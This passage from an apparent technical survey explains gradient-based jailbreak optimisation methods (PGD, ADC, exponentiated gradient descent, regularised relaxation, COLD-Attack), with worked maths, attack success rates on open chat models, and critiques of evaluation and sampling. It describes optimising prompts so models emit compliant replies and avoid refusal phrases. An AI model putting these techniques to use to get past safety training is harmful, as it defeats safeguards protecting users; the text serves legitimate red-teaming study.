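PEZ did no better than GBDA in Zou and colleagues' tests on chat models, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) also found that PEZ underperformed for jailbreaks. One likely reason is that PEZ follows the gradient until another token is nearest and, unlike GCG, doesn't compare candidates by their exact loss.

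### PGD: staying on the simplex

Geisler and colleagues also used weighted mixtures in their 2024 paper, but without the random draws. Their method adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image models. PGD takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. Token weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the set of all vectors that meet these constraints is called the probability simplex. With three tokens, the simplex is a triangle with a real token at each corner.

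Suppose a position starts with the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a gradient step takes them to (0.9, 0.2, −0.1). These numbers still add up to 1, but one is negative. The projection subtracts the same threshold ψ from every entry and sets anything below zero to zero:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0), with ψ = (sum of the kept entries − 1) / (number kept).

The algorithm decides which entries to keep by going through them from largest to smallest and recalculating the threshold for each one. It stops at the first entry that does not exceed its threshold.

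| Entries included | Threshold | Is the newest entry above it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.2, −0.1 | 0 | No |

The algorithm keeps two entries and subtracts 0.05 from each, which gives (0.85, 0.15, 0). *Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives a short proof that this procedure always finds the nearest point. Sorting the entries takes the most computation.

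The projection has removed one token completely, which softmax cannot do. Repeated projections therefore tend to leave only a few tokens at each position. In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, Geisler and colleagues saw the number of tokens per position fall from about 65,000 to about 10.

A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight is spread. It measures the spread by the Gini index,

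G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

which is 0 for a single token and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The original weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have a Gini index of 0.62, and the projected weights have 1 − 0.7225 − 0.0225 = 0.255. All mixtures of the same tokens with the same Gini index lie at the same distance from the even mixture. To enforce a limit, PGD pushes any mixture that is too even straight outwards until it reaches the required distance.

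With a limit of 0.2, for example, (0.85, 0.15, 0) becomes about (0.887, 0.113, 0). If the push makes a weight negative, PGD applies the simplex projection again. The result may then miss the limit slightly, but Geisler and colleagues expect repeated steps to reach it.

In the first toy example, limiting G narrows the gap in loss between mixtures and real tokens. With tokens at −1 and +1 and loss x², a mixture has a loss of 1 − 2G. The even mixture has G = 0.5 and a loss of 0, so the gap to a real token is 1. With a limit of 0.2, the lowest possible loss is 0.6 and the gap shrinks to 0.4. A limit of 0 allows only real tokens. Gradually tightening the limit lets the search move freely among mixtures at first and settle on real tokens later.

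PGD can also relax the length of the prompt. It gives each position a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the token there influences the model's attention layers, which pass information between positions. At 0 the token has no influence, so gradient descent can gradually add or remove tokens. After every step, PGD takes the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the exact loss of the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far. The discretisation gap can still waste steps, but PGD only returns text whose loss it has measured.

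### How well did PGD work?

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on 100 jailbreak requests, judging success by string matching. The table gives their results for Vicuna-7B after 60 seconds per request.

| Method | ASR at 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD succeeded on four more requests than GCG, which is too few to show that it finds better prompts. The evidence that PGD is faster is stronger. It matched GCG's success with as little as a tenth of the compute, because each of its steps needs far fewer passes through the model. GBDA's steps took just as little compute, so compute alone does not explain why PGD beat it.

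The times are averages over a batch. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, so a batch that ran for 25 minutes would count as 60 seconds per request. Batching saves time for someone testing thousands of requests, but a single request would not finish in 60 seconds. The researchers also chose PGD's settings on Vicuna-7B using half of the test requests, which may have improved its results on that model. They tuned GBDA at least as extensively.

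The ablation, which adds PGD's components one at a time, measured the mean target loss on Vicuna-7B.

| Version of PGD | Mean target loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex projection only | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| With variable length | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| With variable length and entropy limit | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The total improvement is about one standard error, so these figures do not establish that either addition helps. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. The entropy limit may add little because the simplex projection already produces sparse mixtures.

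They also observed that PGD could run for many steps without finding a better text, and concluded that effective discrete prompts seem much harder to find than relaxed ones. PGD has made the gap between relaxed and discrete prompts manageable, but has not eliminated it.

A later test by Geisler and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, used a stricter judge. It covered 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark that comes with a trained model for judging replies. These are the results with the ordinary target loss:

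| Model | PGD | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 86% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 54% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 32% |

PGD did much better than GCG on Llama 3 but much worse on Llama 2, so which method looks better depends on the model tested. The set-ups also differed, since PGD optimised text on both sides of the request and GCG optimised only a shorter suffix.

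### ADC: from many tokens to one

PGD tightens its limit on a schedule. Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), the method of Hu and colleagues, instead lets the model's predictions decide how many tokens each position may hold. At every step it counts how many tokens of the target reply the model would get wrong, and allows

S = exp(number of wrong tokens)

tokens per position. Eleven wrong tokens give a limit of about 60,000, which is no restriction at all for a vocabulary of 32,000. Three give about 20. When the model predicts the whole target correctly, S is 1 and every position must hold a single token. If that causes new mistakes, the limit rises again and the search regains some room.

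S is usually not a whole number, so ADC lets some positions hold one more token than others. With one wrong token, S is about 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix ADC would keep three tokens at 14 positions and two at the other 6. To enforce the limit, ADC keeps the largest weights, sets the rest to zero and rescales. If it kept two entries of (0.9, 0.2, −0.1), it would divide both by 1.1 and get about (0.82, 0.18, 0). The nearest point on the simplex is (0.85, 0.15, 0), as PGD found, but ADC's rescaling is simple to compute and worked well in practice.

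Hu and colleagues also argue against producing the weights with softmax, as GBDA does. If w is the vector of logits behind a mixture, the gradient of the loss for one logit is

∂L/∂wₖ = πₖ (∂L/∂πₖ − Σⱼ πⱼ ∂L/∂πⱼ).

The factor πₖ shrinks the gradient for a token with a weight of 0.001 to about a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Once the search has nearly discarded a token, it can hardly bring it back and may get stuck. ADC updates the weights directly, so even a token with zero weight can return. This argument applies most clearly to plain gradient descent. GBDA uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry's gradient by its recent size, which should partly offset the shrinkage.

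An ablation on AdvBench gives the clearest evidence about the discretisation gap. Using HarmBench's judge, Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with keeping the number of tokens per position fixed throughout the search.

| Tokens allowed per position | ASR on Vicuna-7B | ASR on Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

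Allowing only one token removes the freedom of the relaxation, and both Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 became harder to attack. Allowing three did no harm on Vicuna-7B but ruined the attack on Llama 2. A mixture of three tokens is very sparse compared with a vocabulary of 32,000, but it could still be too far from real text. How far is tolerable evidently depends on the model, which is a reason to adapt the limit during the search.

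On the same 520 requests, GCG succeeded on 53.8% for Llama 2 and 99.4% for Vicuna-7B. ADC's computing limit was slightly lower than GCG's, and ADC took about half as long on Llama 2. But ADC runs from several starting points at once and stops as soon as one succeeds, so part of its advantage may come from having more chances to produce a text that passes the check.

ADC was less successful at making Llama 2 produce an exact string, succeeding for 32.6% of the strings compared with 41.3% for GCG. Hu and colleagues noticed that ADC slowed down once the loss was low, so they built a combined version that passes ADC's best text to GCG for a short final search, where token replacement works better than gradient descent. The combined version succeeded for 75.4% of the strings and used less computation than either method alone.

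### Exponentiated gradient descent: multiplying instead of projecting

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, keep the weights on the simplex by multiplying them. Exponentiated gradient descent updates each weight by

πᵢ ← πᵢ exp(−η gᵢ) / Z,

where gᵢ is the gradient for that weight, η is the step size and Z is the sum of all the numerators. An exponential is always positive, so no weight can become negative, and dividing by Z makes the weights add up to 1.

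In the earlier example, the gradient step took (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.2, −0.1) by adding 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. Exponentiated gradient descent instead multiplies the weights by the exponentials of these numbers, about 1.49, 0.90 and 0.74, and rescales to get about (0.64, 0.23, 0.13). This method changes the weights less than PGD and keeps the third token, which PGD had already dropped.

A token with a small weight can still recover quickly. If a token's weight starts at 0.001 and doubles relative to its rivals' at every step, it holds about half the total weight after ten steps. The method therefore largely avoids Hu and colleagues' objection to softmax, although a weight of exactly zero would stay at zero.

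Multiplication does not produce sparse mixtures by itself, so Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss:

F(X) − τ H(X) + τ KL(X̃ | X).

F is the target loss, X is the table of weights, and X̃ is the same table with each position rounded to its heaviest token. H is the entropy, which is higher for more even mixtures, so subtracting it favours them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Here it equals −log of the largest weight at each position, plus a constant, so it favours sharper mixtures. The coefficient τ grows during the search.

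The two terms have opposite effects on sparsity, although Biswas and colleagues credit both with making the mixtures sparser. For a choice between two tokens, the sum of the terms is lowest when the weights are about 0.78 and 0.22, so the terms alone would not make the search settle on a single token. In the experiment, the largest weight at each position rose markedly when both terms were used. The researchers did not test them separately, but the formula suggests that the KL term caused the increase.

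They also prove that the basic update converges to a critical point of the loss if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small enough. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover the version they ran, which adds Adam. The proof also applies only to the relaxed loss, so it gives no guarantee about the text obtained by rounding.

### Free vectors with a pull towards the average

The same research group had earlier tried a method without weights. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, optimise a free vector at each position and replace it with the nearest token at the end. To stop the vectors drifting far from all real tokens, they add a penalty to the loss:

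(λ/2) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²,

where eᵢ is the vector at position i and ē is the average of all token embeddings.

A vector can be close to the average embedding but far from every token. With tokens at −1 and +1, for example, the average is 0, where the discretisation gap is largest. The penalty is more reasonable in a real model, because most embeddings cluster around the average and a vector far outside the cluster resembles none of them.

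When Chacko and colleagues removed the penalty, the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 58.5% to 19.5%, about the same as for SoftPromptThreats, an earlier free-vector attack whose vectors they had rounded to the nearest tokens. On Llama 2 it fell only from 40.5% to 33%, still far above the 6% for SoftPromptThreats. Most of the gain over SoftPromptThreats on Llama 2 must therefore have come from other changes, such as adding noise, limiting gradient size and adjusting step sizes during the search. SoftPromptThreats was not designed to produce text. A researcher who can feed vectors directly into a model, for example to train it against such attacks, does not need to round them.

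Both papers from this group used the same 200 requests per model and the same two judges, so their results can go into one table. A reply counted as a success only if a judge based on Llama 3 classified it as carrying out the request and a second model gave it a harm score above 5.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Exponentiated gradient | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 38% |
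| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% | 63% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46% | 60% | 67% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| MPT | 43% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 52% |

The older method, regularised relaxation, did better than exponentiated gradient descent on all five models, but Biswas and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Chacko and colleagues chose a separate initial step size for each model, while Biswas and colleagues mostly used a single one.

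PGD's results need more caution. Its code was not public, so Chacko and colleagues wrote their own version. They gave every method the same number of steps, which was a twentieth of what PGD's developers allowed it in their 2025 test. The methods also used different amounts of computation, since one GCG step takes far more than one step of any gradient method.

Absolute success rates vary even more between papers. GCG's ASR on Vicuna-7B is 99.4% in Hu and colleagues' tests, 86% in Geisler and colleagues' and 25.5% here. The requests, judges and search lengths all differed, so a new method's percentage means little without the GCG result from the same experiment.

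### Fluency is easy to add but rarely tested

Once the text is relaxed, a researcher can add any differentiable requirement to the loss, as GBDA did with fluency and similarity. The later jailbreak methods mostly did not add such requirements. Geisler and colleagues mention that PGD's loss could include a term for low perplexity, and expect the variable length to help lower it, but their experiments did not test this. Chacko and colleagues say that their suffixes may look meaningless to people, and Biswas and colleagues leave evading perplexity filters to future work. COLD-Attack does include fluency in its objective. Like GBDA, it optimises logits, but it adds its random noise to the updates, a procedure called Langevin dynamics.

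## How does the energy-based method build a prompt?

Guo and colleagues built COLD-Attack from COLD (constrained decoding with Langevin dynamics), a method for ordinary writing tasks that Qin, Welleck and colleagues introduced in *COLD Decoding* (2022). COLD is designed to let a language model, without retraining, meet requirements that are hard to satisfy when writing from left to right, such as using a given set of words or leading up to a fixed last sentence. It expresses the requirements as an energy, samples a table of logits with low energy, and turns the table into text. COLD-Attack keeps these three stages and adds the target loss to the energy.

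### Requirements as an energy

Suppose the task is to write a sentence that contains the words "soup" and "winter". Each requirement gets a term Eᵢ, which is lower the better the text y meets it, and a weight λᵢ, which sets how much it counts. The energy is the weighted sum

E(y) = Σ λᵢ Eᵢ(y),

and it defines a probability for every text:

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z.

Z, called the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

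In this example, only three texts exist. The table lists each text's invented fluency score, where lower is better, and its number of missing keywords. Fluency has a weight of 1 and missing keywords a weight of 2.

| Text | Fluency | Missing keywords | Energy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My grandmother made soup in winter | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| My grandmother made soup on Sundays | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.18 |
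| Soup winter soup winter soup winter | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.01 |

The weights can change which sentence has the lowest energy. If the keyword weight were 0.2 instead of 2, the second sentence would have the lowest energy, 1.7 against 2, although it lacks a required word.

In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) explain that adding energies works like a logical "and". If each energy is 0 when its requirement holds and very large when it doesn't, the sum is 0 only for texts that meet every requirement. But COLD's terms are graded, so a very good score on one term can make up for a poor score on another. Dai and Du add that combining energies works in practice only if the terms are accurate and their scales are compatible.

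In the toy example, Z is about 0.168. For real texts of twenty tokens, Z would be a sum over about 10⁹⁰ sequences. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) gives this as the reason nobody can sample from such a distribution directly.

Fortunately, much of what a search needs does not depend on Z. The first sentence in the table is exp(3.5 − 2), or about 4.5, times as likely as the second, whatever Z is. The gradient does not depend on Z either. Taking logarithms gives

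log p(y) = −E(y) − log Z,

and Z is the same for every y, so its gradient is zero. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, use this step to justify the same kind of sampling. The direction in which a text becomes more probable is simply the direction in which its energy falls.

### Noisy steps on a table of logits

Text is discrete and has no gradient, so COLD uses a continuous relaxation. Like GBDA, it stores a table of logits with one row for each position. It feeds the language model the resulting mixtures of tokens, which Qin and colleagues call soft tokens.

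To get a starting table, COLD has the language model write a text by taking its most likely token at each position, and keeps the logits from that pass. It then updates the whole table repeatedly:

Y ← Y − η ∇E(Y) + ε.

Y is the table, η is the step size and ε is random noise drawn afresh from a normal distribution for each entry. This update rule is called Langevin dynamics. Without the noise, it would be plain gradient descent, which always ends at the same table when it starts from the same one. With noise, separate runs can produce different texts, and a run can escape a region where every small change raises the energy. Qin and colleagues start with a lot of noise and reduce it in stages, so the search explores widely at first and then settles.

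In early experiments, the starting table made little difference. But Yuan and colleagues found that their related method was slow when it started from random noise, so they started from a reply that the model had already written.

In theory, with shrinking steps and the right amount of noise, the updates eventually produce samples from exp(−E)/Z. However, *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) disputes that COLD samples from the intended distribution over real texts.

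### The fluency term

COLD judges fluency by comparing each soft token with the language model's prediction for that position. If p(v) is the probability the model gives token v after the preceding soft tokens, and q(v) is the weight of v in the soft token, the cost at that position is

−Σ p(v) log q(v),

a quantity known as the cross-entropy. The fluency term adds up this cost over all positions.

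Take a vocabulary of three tokens. The model predicts probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the soft token has weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The cost is

−(0.7 log 0.5 + 0.2 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2) = 0.887.

The lowest possible value is 0.802, which the soft token reaches when its weights equal the model's probabilities. The difference of 0.085 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

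If the model's prediction stays fixed, the gradient of this cost with respect to each logit is q(v) − p(v), here (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A step of size 1 without noise therefore adds 0.2 to the first logit and subtracts 0.1 from the others. The weights become about (0.57, 0.26, 0.17) and the cost falls to 0.838. If the step also added noise of (−0.3, 0.5, 0), the weights would instead be about (0.42, 0.41, 0.17). The second token would then have almost as much weight as the first, and the search might build a different sentence around it.

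This gradient also avoids Hu and colleagues' objection to softmax. A token with a weight of 0.001 and a predicted probability of 0.7 has a gradient of −0.699, so the fluency term can quickly raise a token's weight even when it is close to zero. The objection still applies to the other energy terms.

GBDA's fluency penalty swaps the two distributions in COLD's fluency term, averaging −log p with the weights q. Suppose the soft token moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which is nearly a real token. GBDA's penalty falls from 1.12 to 0.39, but COLD's fluency term rises from 0.887 to 1.396. COLD's term is lowest when the mixture is as uncertain as the language model, so it does not push the search toward real tokens. The other terms and the decoding step have to determine the choice of words.

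### Turning the logits into words

Qin and colleagues warn that the simplest way to decode the final table, taking the token with the highest logit at each position, can produce clumsy text even when the energy includes fluency, because other terms compete with the fluency term. In the keyword task, for example, the energy rewards the word "soup" wherever it appears, so "soup" may have the highest logit in places where it makes no sense.

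Choosing each token separately can also mix parts of different sentences, as GBDA's independent draws do. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes the same problem in translation, where a system that assigns probability to both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" may produce "Danke Dank".

COLD therefore uses the language model to shortlist tokens. It builds the text from left to right, and at each position it takes the model's k most likely next tokens, given the words already chosen, and picks the one with the highest logit in the table. Suppose the text so far is "My grandmother made soup in" and k is 3.

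| Token | Logit in the table | In the model's top three? |
|---|---|---|
| soup | 4.5 | No |
| winter | 4.0 | Yes |
| the | 3.0 | Yes |
| summer | 1.0 | Yes |

Choosing the token with the highest logit would give "soup in soup". The shortlist excludes the second "soup", and "winter" has the highest logit of the three tokens that remain.

The shortlist size, k, determines how much the energy can influence the text. With k = 1, the table would have no effect, because the method would always choose the model's most probable token. If k equalled the size of the vocabulary, the method would always choose the token with the highest logit in the table. Qin and colleagues tested values in between on the task of writing a sentence to link a given opening to a given ending, and human raters scored the results out of five.

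| k | Grammar | Fit with the opening | Fit with the ending | Overall coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.38 | 3.99 | 2.88 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 3.84 | 3.09 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 3.80 | 3.54 | 3.03 | 2.84 |

A longer shortlist made the grammar worse. It helped the sentence fit the ending at first, but going beyond ten tokens brought no further gain, probably because the poorer language began to obscure the meaning. In the tasks with keywords, the researchers also added the required words to every shortlist, since the model might never have ranked them highly enough.

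*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) criticizes this design, describing COLD's energy as a heuristic for selecting among candidates from the language model. That is a fair description of the last stage, but even a short list of candidates leaves a lot of choice. Two candidates at each of ten positions allow 1,024 texts, and each choice changes the candidates at later positions.

### How well does COLD write?

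Qin and colleagues compared COLD on keyword tasks with NeuroLogic, a search algorithm designed to include required words. COLD's sentences contained 94.5% of the required words, against 91.0% for NeuroLogic, but their perplexity was higher, at 55 against 29. Human raters also found them less fluent, scoring them 2.07 out of 3 against 2.53. Given "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", COLD wrote "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients." The sentence is grammatical and includes all four words, but "sink soap" is an odd phrase that seems to result from having to include both words.

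COLD did better at linking an opening to an ending. One test story began with Arnold being scared of cats and ended with him leaving his girlfriend. A model that saw only the opening wrote that Arnold was afraid of the dark. COLD wrote, "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover," which explains the ending despite the missing article. Across 200 such stories, COLD's sentences scored 2.96 out of 5 for overall coherence, compared with 2.70 for the model that saw only the opening and 2.87 for DeLorean, an earlier gradient method.

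The energy for this task had several terms, and the researchers removed three of them one at a time. The grammar score rose in every case, from 4.17 to between 4.35 and 4.61, while the overall coherence score fell from 2.83 to between 2.69 and 2.80. The drops in coherence are small for a test of 125 stories, but the pattern fits the explanation that the terms compete.

Two later papers tested COLD on writing about a topic using at least one of its keywords. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) compared it with their own method, BOLT, which adds adjustable biases to a model's logits as it writes from left to right. Pynadath and Zhang compared both with DAB, which uses gradients to pick real tokens, then biases the model's writing towards them.

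| Test | Method | Texts with a keyword | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Khalifa and Wang | COLD | 100% | 15.9 |
| Liu, Khalifa and Wang | BOLT | 100% | 8.9 |
| Pynadath and Zhang | COLD | 100% | 242 |
| Pynadath and Zhang | BOLT | 99.1% | 32 |
| Pynadath and Zhang | DAB | 99.0% | 23.4 |

COLD's perplexity was 15 times higher in one test than in the other, although both used a large version of GPT-2 to score the texts. Its fluency evidently depends heavily on the set-up. Low perplexity also did not guarantee good writing. One COLD text printed by Liu, Khalifa and Wang includes the words "the only time the keyboard is on the keyboard, keyboard".

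In both tests, COLD's output nearly always included a keyword but was less fluent than text from methods that generate from left to right. Liu, Khalifa and Wang attribute the lower fluency to optimising the logits without considering how each token depends on earlier ones. The fluency term does account for earlier positions, but only as mixtures of tokens. Pynadath and Zhang attribute the problem to the continuous space itself, where each step changes the text only slightly, so the search explores few alternatives.

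BOLT's advantage shrank when the task was harder. When sentences had to include an average of about 4.5 keywords, BOLT covered 99.2% of them with a perplexity of 34.6, while COLD covered 94.7% with a perplexity of 18.6. BOLT needed more rounds of adjustment to fit in all the keywords, which disrupted the model's natural phrasing.

### From writing a sentence to attacking a model

COLD's energy can include any differentiable score, so changing the task mostly means changing the terms. Yuan and colleagues use the same method to make a model's replies safer. Their energy favours replies that have high probability under the original model and score highly on a reward model trained on human preferences. Guo and colleagues instead apply the method to the prompt, using four kinds of energy term.

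**Attack success.** This is the target loss, the same quantity that GCG minimises.

**Fluency.** COLD-Attack uses COLD's cross-entropy term, with predictions from the language model.

To keep a rewritten request close in meaning to the original, COLD-Attack averages the token embeddings of each text and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The cosine is 1 when the averages point the same way and lower otherwise. For example, if "leek" has the embedding (1, 0) and "soup" has (0, 1), then "leek soup" averages (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine with "soup" is about 0.71.

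An average of word vectors ignores word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" get a similarity score of 1. Adding "not" to a long sentence would also change the average only slightly. GBDA's similarity penalty distinguishes such sentences better because it compares vectors that depend on context. COLD-Attack relies on its fluency term and target loss to rule out rearrangements that change the meaning, but neither measures meaning directly.

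Guo and colleagues define this term on the discrete text, so the gradient needs a way to reach the logits. BOLT and the method of Yuan and colleagues both use the straight-through estimator. For example, it replaces the soft token (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the real token (1, 0, 0) in the calculation, but applies the gradient as if it had used the soft token. PEZ similarly computes a gradient at real tokens and uses it to update a continuous copy.

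**Wording.** The last term rewards particular words or phrases. It comes from *Don't Take It Literally* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a training loss that does not penalise a translation for having the right phrase in a different place. The loss is based on the expected number of times a phrase occurs. For a single word, this is the sum of its weights at each position. If the weights of "winter" at three positions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, its expected count is 0.9. For a phrase, the weights of its words at neighbouring positions are multiplied, and the products are added. If "leek" has weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and "soup" has weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected count of "leek soup" is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33.

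A smooth count like this has a gradient, so the search can increase it gradually, which it couldn't do with a yes-or-no check for the word. Its weakness is that three weights of 0.3 for "winter" also add up to 0.9, even though another token might outrank "winter" at every position. Liu, Yang and colleagues noticed that spreading probability evenly over positions could ruin training, so they changed their loss to favour concentrating a phrase in one place.

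COLD-Attack uses the wording term either to encourage keywords, such as cheerful ones that give the prompt a positive tone, or to discourage phrases typical of refusals. Guo and colleagues print the same formula for both, but discouraging a phrase requires the opposite sign. The term discourages these phrases in the prompt, so any effect on the model's reply is indirect. The signs in the COLD paper need similar care because the terms are scores to be maximised, but the energies for the individual tasks lack the minus sign in the general definition.

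The weights have to balance terms on very different scales. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, but the target loss has no upper limit and the fluency term grows with the length of the text. Weights that work well for one model or length may therefore work badly for another, which is the problem with scales that Dai and Du describe.

### Three places for the text

Guo and colleagues combine the terms differently depending on where the optimised text y goes. In the table, x is the original request and r is fixed text that follows y.

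| Setting | Prompt | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | x, then y | λ₁ target loss + λ₂ fluency of x and y + λ₃ wording of y |
| Paraphrase | y alone | λ₁ target loss + λ₂ fluency of y + λ₃ similarity of y to x |
| Insertion | x, then y, then r | λ₁ target loss + λ₂ fluency of all three + λ₃ wording of y |

The similarity term is the negative of the cosine, so that a closer match lowers the energy.

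The cooking assistant from earlier, which had learned to withhold its leek soup recipe, can illustrate all three settings. In the continuation setting, the request for the recipe stays unchanged and the search adds text after it. Like an ordinary adversarial suffix, this text should make the reply "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup" more likely, but it should also read as a natural continuation of the request.

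In the paraphrase setting, the search rewrites the whole request. "Give me a recipe for leek soup" might become "Tell me how to cook soup from leeks". The similarity term is essential because the search could otherwise satisfy the other two terms with a prompt about something else. Adding a wording term also lets the researcher choose the tone.

In the insertion setting, the request comes first and a fixed instruction, such as "Write the recipe as a poem," comes last. The search generates a passage that connects the two. The fixed instruction controls the form of the reply, and the passage is optimised to make the model comply.

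This is close to COLD's task of linking an opening to an ending, for which Qin and colleagues used a term that scores how likely the language model finds the fixed ending after the soft tokens:

−Σ log p(rₖ | x, y, r₁ … rₖ₋₁).

The tokens rₖ are fixed, so the search can lower this term only by changing y. If y is about bicycles, an instruction about a recipe is improbable, so the gradient pushes y towards cooking. Qin and colleagues also used a second language model, trained to predict text from right to left, to score the new sentence based on the words after it.

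### Compared with GCG and left-to-right search

GCG works with real text at every step, so any low loss it finds belongs to a prompt that a person could type, but it is slow and changes only one token at a time. COLD-Attack uses the gradient of the whole energy to adjust the logits at all positions together, so it can change the subject of a passage without replacing tokens one by one.

COLD-Attack produces real text only once, at the end. Until then, the energy is computed on mixtures of tokens, and decoding may replace the token with the most weight in a mixture with another one from the shortlist. The discretisation gap can therefore undo some of the improvement after the search can no longer correct it. PGD, by contrast, converts its mixture to text after every step and keeps the best text so far. Guo and colleagues compensate by drawing several samples for each request and having another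 language model pick the one that gets the most compliant reply, so COLD-Attack's success rates count the best of several attempts.

AutoDAN-Zhu has the opposite strengths because it adds only real tokens but cannot revise them later. COLD-Attack applies its requirements, such as matching the meaning of a request or leading into a fixed ending, to the complete text, so they can influence the first word as much as the last. Guo and colleagues say this is why their method can handle paraphrasing.

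COLD-Attack's decoding step also works from left to right, so the contrast is only partial. The language model produces each shortlist of tokens from the request and the words already chosen, without using the fixed text that comes afterwards. The logits carry information about that ending, but the decoder uses them only to choose among the shortlisted tokens. It therefore cannot use a word that would connect the passage to the ending if that word is too unlikely given the words before it.

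## Does the sampler draw from the distribution it is given?

An energy E gives every text a probability, exp(−E)/Z. A faithful sampler, if it runs for long enough, returns each text with exactly that probability. In theory, Langevin dynamics does this on continuous spaces, but the 2023 preprint *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* argued that it loses this property when adapted to text. The published version, *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024), examines COLD and two later methods, MuCoLa and structured Voronoi sampling, and finds that none of the three converges, in general, to the distribution over texts that its energy defines.

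### A case with two tokens

Suppose a text has two positions, x₁ and x₂, and the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1. The energy is −x₁x₂, which is −1 when the tokens agree and +1 when they differ. Two texts agree and two differ, so the probability of agreement is

e / (e + e⁻¹) = 0.881.

Adding c(x₁² + x₂²)/2 to the energy raises the energy of all four texts by c, because the square of either token is 1. The change cancels when we divide by Z, so the correct answer is still 0.881 for every c.

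A relaxed sampler also moves through the points between and beyond the tokens, where the extra term does make a difference. Over the whole plane, exp(−E) is a Gaussian density in which x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 1/c. If we draw a point and round each coordinate to the nearest token, the tokens agree whenever the coordinates have the same sign. The probability of that is

1/2 + arcsin(1/c)/π,

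which is 0.667 for c = 2 and 0.532 for c = 10. For c of 1 or less, the energy does not rise along the line x₁ = x₂, so the density has an infinite total and defines no distribution at all. A c of about 1.07 would give the right answer, but only someone who already knew the answer could choose it.

Du and colleagues point out that COLD avoids the infinite total because it works with mixtures of tokens, which stay within the region between real tokens. But the error remains even in a bounded region. If we restrict both coordinates to between −1 and +1 and set c to 0, the probability that the rounded samples agree is only 0.623.

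### Why each method misses its target

COLD samples incorrectly because its energy defines probabilities for real texts, while its noisy steps explore a density over all the points in between. The amount of space around a text therefore affects how often it comes up. In an example from Du and colleagues, "water" and "beer" have the same energy, but "beer" has several slang synonyms close by. The sampler lands near each word equally often, but many of the points near "beer" round to a synonym, so "beer" itself appears too rarely. COLD's final stage, in which a language model shortlists the tokens, changes the probabilities again.

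MuCoLa, the method of Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, stores one embedding per position instead of a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which saves a great deal of memory. It also replaces fixed weights with thresholds. The weight on a requirement rises while the text violates it and falls once the text complies, so nobody has to balance terms on different scales by hand. After every noisy step, MuCoLa moves each vector to the nearest token embedding:

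x ← Proj(x − (α/2) ∇E(x) + √α ξ),

where α sets the step size and ξ is random noise. Kumar and colleagues added this projection because, without it, most of the low-energy solutions they found were garbled.

The projection keeps the search on real text, but it also means the update uses only the gradients at real tokens, never the energy values. Two energy functions can have identical gradients at every token and still assign different probabilities to the texts. MuCoLa would behave the same way for both, so it can sample correctly from at most one of the two distributions. The two-token case shows the converse, where energy functions define the same probabilities but have different gradients.

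| c | Correct probability of agreement | Relaxed density, rounded | MuCoLa with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
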